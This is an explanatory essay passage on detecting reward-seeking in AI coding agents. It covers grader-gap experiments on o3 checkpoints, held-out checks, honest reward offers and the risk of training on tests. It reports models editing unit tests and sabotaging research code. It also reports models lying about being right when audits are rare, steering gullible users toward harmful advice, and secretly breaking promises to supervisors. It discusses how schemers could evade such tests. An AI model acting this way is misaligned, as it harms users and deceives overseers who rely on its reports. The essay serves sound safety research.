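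Training a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this problem for GPT-4.1. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the training instruction was repeated, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. Similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Training on its own responses did not help Qwen3-32B.

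Mixing in good data can hide a problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training code, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced the rate with the Python format to 0.41%, which was still ten times the rate without that format.

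Anthropic's model showed the same split after reinforcement learning. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, including by sabotaging research code. More varied safety training helped, which is a reason to spread decorrelated episodes over many kinds of task.

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. The model could read notes on each user's history and character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. In one comparison, two users with the same name sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The model gave sensible advice to the user described as independent, but told the one described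 as gullible that his family and staff were to blame.

The rare cases here rewarded bad behavior, whereas decorrelated episodes reward good behavior, but their share is the same as in the earlier example of 20 decorrelated episodes in 1,000. If the coding agent can recognize those 20 as easily as the model recognized gullible users, it may learn to work honestly in those episodes and nowhere else. However, the notes were an unusually clear clue. In follow-up experiments where half the users were exploitable, the model could also learn from subtler differences, but it sometimes had more trouble telling the users apart.

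The usual remedies did little. Making standard safety data up to 75% of the training data hardly reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the model from lying about failed reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. After a ticketing error, for example, it warned a user that watching subtitled films can be tiring.

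IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of work presented at a 2026 conference, describes the experiment closest to having a trusted check on only some episodes. Models answered questions and then graded themselves, with occasional audits. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim that they were right whether or not they were. Suppose a false claim gets a reward of 1 if it isn't audited, and an honest admission of error gets 0. With audits in 5% of episodes, lying earns more reward on average than honesty unless the penalty for getting caught is at least 19. Raising the penalty works only while the model can't tell which episodes have an audit.

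## Testing whether a trained model follows the grader

Suppose the coding agent has finished training on decorrelated episodes and no longer changes correct functions to satisfy faulty tests. More tests of the same kind can't show whether it now aims for working programs or has learned to expect hidden checks, because both kinds of agent pass them. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | outcome-seeker) / P(pass | reward-seeker)

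where the odds compare outcome-seeking with reward-seeking. If an outcome-seeker passes 97% of these tests and a reward-seeker 99%, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.98. A pass is then, if anything, slight evidence of reward-seeking.

Researchers can test whether a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital by trying it at a third one. A reward-seeker carries its beliefs about graders into every test, so a new setting alone may not expose it. A counterfactual test changes those beliefs while keeping the task the same. This gives a reward-seeker a reason to behave differently, but gives none to an agent that wants the program to work. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI built such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

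### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes about its grader is to describe the grader in the prompt. In a note added to short Python problems, the researchers told the model that the grader rewarded one coding style and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They then swapped the preferences and measured how the model's style changed.

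This method could detect grader-following but could not measure it reliably. When the note was in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. Adding one odd line of metadata, which tends to make models consider whether they are being tested, changed these figures to −9 and −5. A capable model may recognize the stated conflict as a test and choose whatever it predicts the evaluator wants to see. At one point, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a trap.

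### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers as though a false claim were true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict them, as in pretraining. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief about one party's preference. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, because a model might imitate behavior it had read about.

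The researchers trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader G rewards some feature *f* and that another party D, such as users or the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate_f(G wants not-f, D wants f)

where rate_f is the share of outputs with the feature.

In the calendar task, *f* could be returning 28 days for February 2024 to satisfy the faulty test. The table shows how often four idealized agents would do this, in percent.

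| Agent's aim | Grader rewards passing the faulty test, users want the right answer | Grader rewards the right answer, users want the faulty test to pass | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the right answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pass the visible tests | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Do what users want | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Do what the grader rewards | 100 | 0 | +100 |

The gap distinguishes a reward-seeker from an agent that passes visible tests out of habit, a distinction ordinary tests often miss. But a gap of zero doesn't mean the agent behaves well, so designers also need to look at the two rates.

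The researchers included the opposing party because of a problem they call belief transfer. An agent that knows only that the grader rewards passing the faulty test may infer that users want this too and pass the test to please them, which would make it look like a reward-seeker. In early experiments without an opposing party, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Its behavior shifted about as much whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the shift whom it was trying to please.

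### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The opposing parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for every combination of style, pair of parties and direction, for a total of 36 models per checkpoint.

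On average over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of coding tasks with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

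Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one condition, the documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two preferences were reversed. The model then got a coding task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in percent.

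| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions, including when this meant being honest against the leadership's wishes. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader's unit tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise without telling the user. The researchers chose that transcript as a clear example. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same difference between the checkpoints.

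The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to break them, and the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises in both conditions than before fine-tuning, perhaps because so many of the documents discussed honesty.

For the main results on style, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate *p* with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Log-odds give more weight to small changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate is already close to its limit. On this scale, the gaps in the honesty test are about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap also rose over training when the researchers used plain rates.

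Better recall of the documents explains part of the rise, since later checkpoints mentioned the planted preferences more often in their reasoning. When the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew, but very few answers from the early checkpoint remained. The models also almost never mentioned what users or the leadership wanted. This would be expected of a reward-seeker, but coding tasks may also make documents about graders easier to recall. The honesty results are harder to explain this way, though those tasks involved code too.

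### Checking the measurement on known models

To check the measurement on models whose aims they already knew, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned each version on examples where it sided with that party in a conflict. On short Python problems, the gaps always favored the party the model was trained to please. For example, when the version trained to please the grader chose between two ways of building a list, the gap favored the grader over users by 81 points.

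The method did less well on the version trained to please users. On three other evaluations, that version's average results slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, because the original model already favored the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well. That is plausible, but someone who didn't know how the model had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those three evaluations.

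Redwood Research supplied two more models, which had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests when it trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The table shows the average grader gap, in percentage points, on the list-building choice in short Python problems.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

Redwood Research had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more strongly. The planted documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models learned something broader than a particular cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to cheat, thought that theirs had mostly learned a set of tricks. Both could be true if a model can learn tricks and also become more sensitive to what graders reward. The gap for Kimi K2.5 was small enough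 that much of what it learned could have been tricks.

### What the gap can miss

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* discusses several limits of its method. The fine-tuned copies are new models, so conclusions about the original hold only if fine-tuning changed nothing relevant except the intended beliefs. The researchers did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated prompts. Differences between the sets of documents could also favor one party, although this can't easily explain why the gap grew across checkpoints trained on the same documents.

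Weak recall is a bigger problem for anyone testing a new model. Models could usually answer direct questions about the planted preferences but often failed to recall them while working on a task. The researchers suspect that complex tasks make this worse. A small gap may therefore mean that the model doesn't follow graders, or that it didn't recall the documents. Most tasks were short and simple, so the results may not apply to agents that work for hours.

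The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Both change their behavior when their beliefs about the grader change. A follow-up could keep the grader's preferences fixed and vary whether the model believes that the grader's verdict will affect its future. A model that pursues reward only as a means should stop trying to satisfy the grader when it believes the verdict will have no effect.

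More capable models might detect that the documents are fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for such doubts and found one in which a model raised the possibility that the information was a red herring, but they could detect only doubts that a model wrote down. Anthropic ran a counterfactual test without planted documents on Claude Fable 5 by suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader, which changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

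The most useful comparison for the coding agent would be between two versions of the same model, one trained with decorrelated episodes and one without. If both versions had a large grader gap but only the first ignored faulty tests, the episodes would have changed the model's expectations about graders more than its aims. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Trusted checks kept out of training

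A simpler test is to keep some trusted outcome checks out of training and see how often work that passes the visible tests fails the held-out checks. For example, designers might leave century years out of every check that sets a training reward, then test the finished agent on February 1900.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares results on visible and held-out tests for long coding tasks. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest did worse on the held-out tests, and the weaker ones did much worse. The difference between strong and weak models may reflect skill as much as honesty, since a model can write buggy code without gaming the tests. For that reason, *Countdown-Code* has a monitor read the solutions and look for values copied from the visible tests.

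*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compares each agent's public score with its score on held-out data. Most runs scored at least slightly worse on the held-out data, but the typical drop was much larger in runs that a language model judged to be reward hacking. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so this difference shows only that its verdicts are consistent with those scores.

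Even a perfect check can miss rare cheating. An agent that cheats in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 held-out tasks without cheating once, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The choice of tasks also matters. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) requires each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the training benchmark but in a different domain, format or set of scenarios, so that a method can't pass by memorizing the training benchmark. For example, designers could train the coding agent on calendar tasks with wrong expected values, then test it on tax calculations with wrong expected values.

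Held-out checks detect bad work but not the reason for it. Redwood Research notes that an agent caught cheating this way might be a reward-seeker or a schemer that cheats so that training won't change it. A pass is even harder to interpret, because a reward-seeker that suspects a hidden check will do good work. If developers used inoculation prompting, which asks the model to cheat during training, they would have to run the held-out checks without that request.

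### Truthful offers of reward

An honest test is meant to reveal a model's motive by truthfully offering it reward for bad behavior. In Redwood Research's version, developers put the model in an isolated container, give it full control of its own weights and training process, and truthfully tell it that it has this control. They then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should do so, since it pursues reward only within the current episode.

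*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses honest tests, which Carlsmith expects to work much less reliably on schemers because they have reasons to look well behaved. Carlsmith also points out that reward-seekers could differ in what they value. One might want a high number in a database and another a good opinion from a human evaluator, so the same offer might not tempt both.

It must also be clear that the developers don't want the behavior they are offering to reward. If they tell the coding agent that it will get full reward for hard-coding three dates, a helpful agent may take this as a request and comply.

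The main difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. As Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* observes, people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and developers control much of what the systems see. Suppose a reward-seeker thinks the offer is genuine with probability *p*. If it is genuine, accepting earns *R* and declining earns nothing. If it is a trap, accepting earns nothing and declining earns 1. Accepting is better on average when

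p > 1/(1 + R)

To accept when *R* = 1, the model has to think the offer is more likely genuine than not. When *R* = 10, a probability above 9% is enough, but a very generous offer may also look more like a trap. Developers can learn little from a refusal unless they know how much the model trusts them. They could build a reputation for keeping their word or train the model to believe them, though Redwood Research warns that both approaches may fail.

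### Training on the test

Training a model until it passes one of these tests can change the result without changing the model's goal. The test is then no longer useful, because its result no longer depends on that goal. Developers will be tempted to train this way when a test reveals a problem.

If developers add held-out checks to the reward, the agent learns to pass them, and passing them no longer indicates how it behaves where nobody checks. Training against honest tests may teach a reward-seeker to stop believing offers. Training a model until its grader gap is zero might make it stop following graders, or might only teach it to disregard facts it learned from this kind of document. In each case, the developers would see the same improvement whether or not the model had stopped following graders. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector lost much of its value in this way.

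Selection can have the same effect without any direct training on the test. Suppose developers try 20 training variants that all produce reward-seekers, and each model has an independent 10% chance of passing the test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developers keep one that passes, they have selected a reward-seeker that the test can't detect. Redwood Research adds that keeping a test out of the training loop isn't enough, because other changes to training can also make a model better at avoiding detection. Developers therefore need to understand why a change improved the result.

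*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes a statistical procedure in which developers stop changing the model, then sample new requirements and examples to test it on. The difference between the model's results on the training requirements and on the wider population of requirements measures how much its training results overstate its performance. A small difference doesn't show that the model performs well, because it could do equally badly on both. The procedure's guarantee holds regardless of how the developers trained the model, but it covers only the kinds of requirement they sample from. If all of those have a grader that the model can recognize, the procedure can't show how the model behaves without one.

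Developers can still act on a bad result without training on the test. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. If the coding agent's grader gap rose sharply partway through a run, developers could look for ordinary tests that had started to reward wrong results, fix them, and measure the gap again with new documents about different preferences. Each round makes the test somewhat less informative, so they would need to keep at least one kind of test unused until they had finished making changes.
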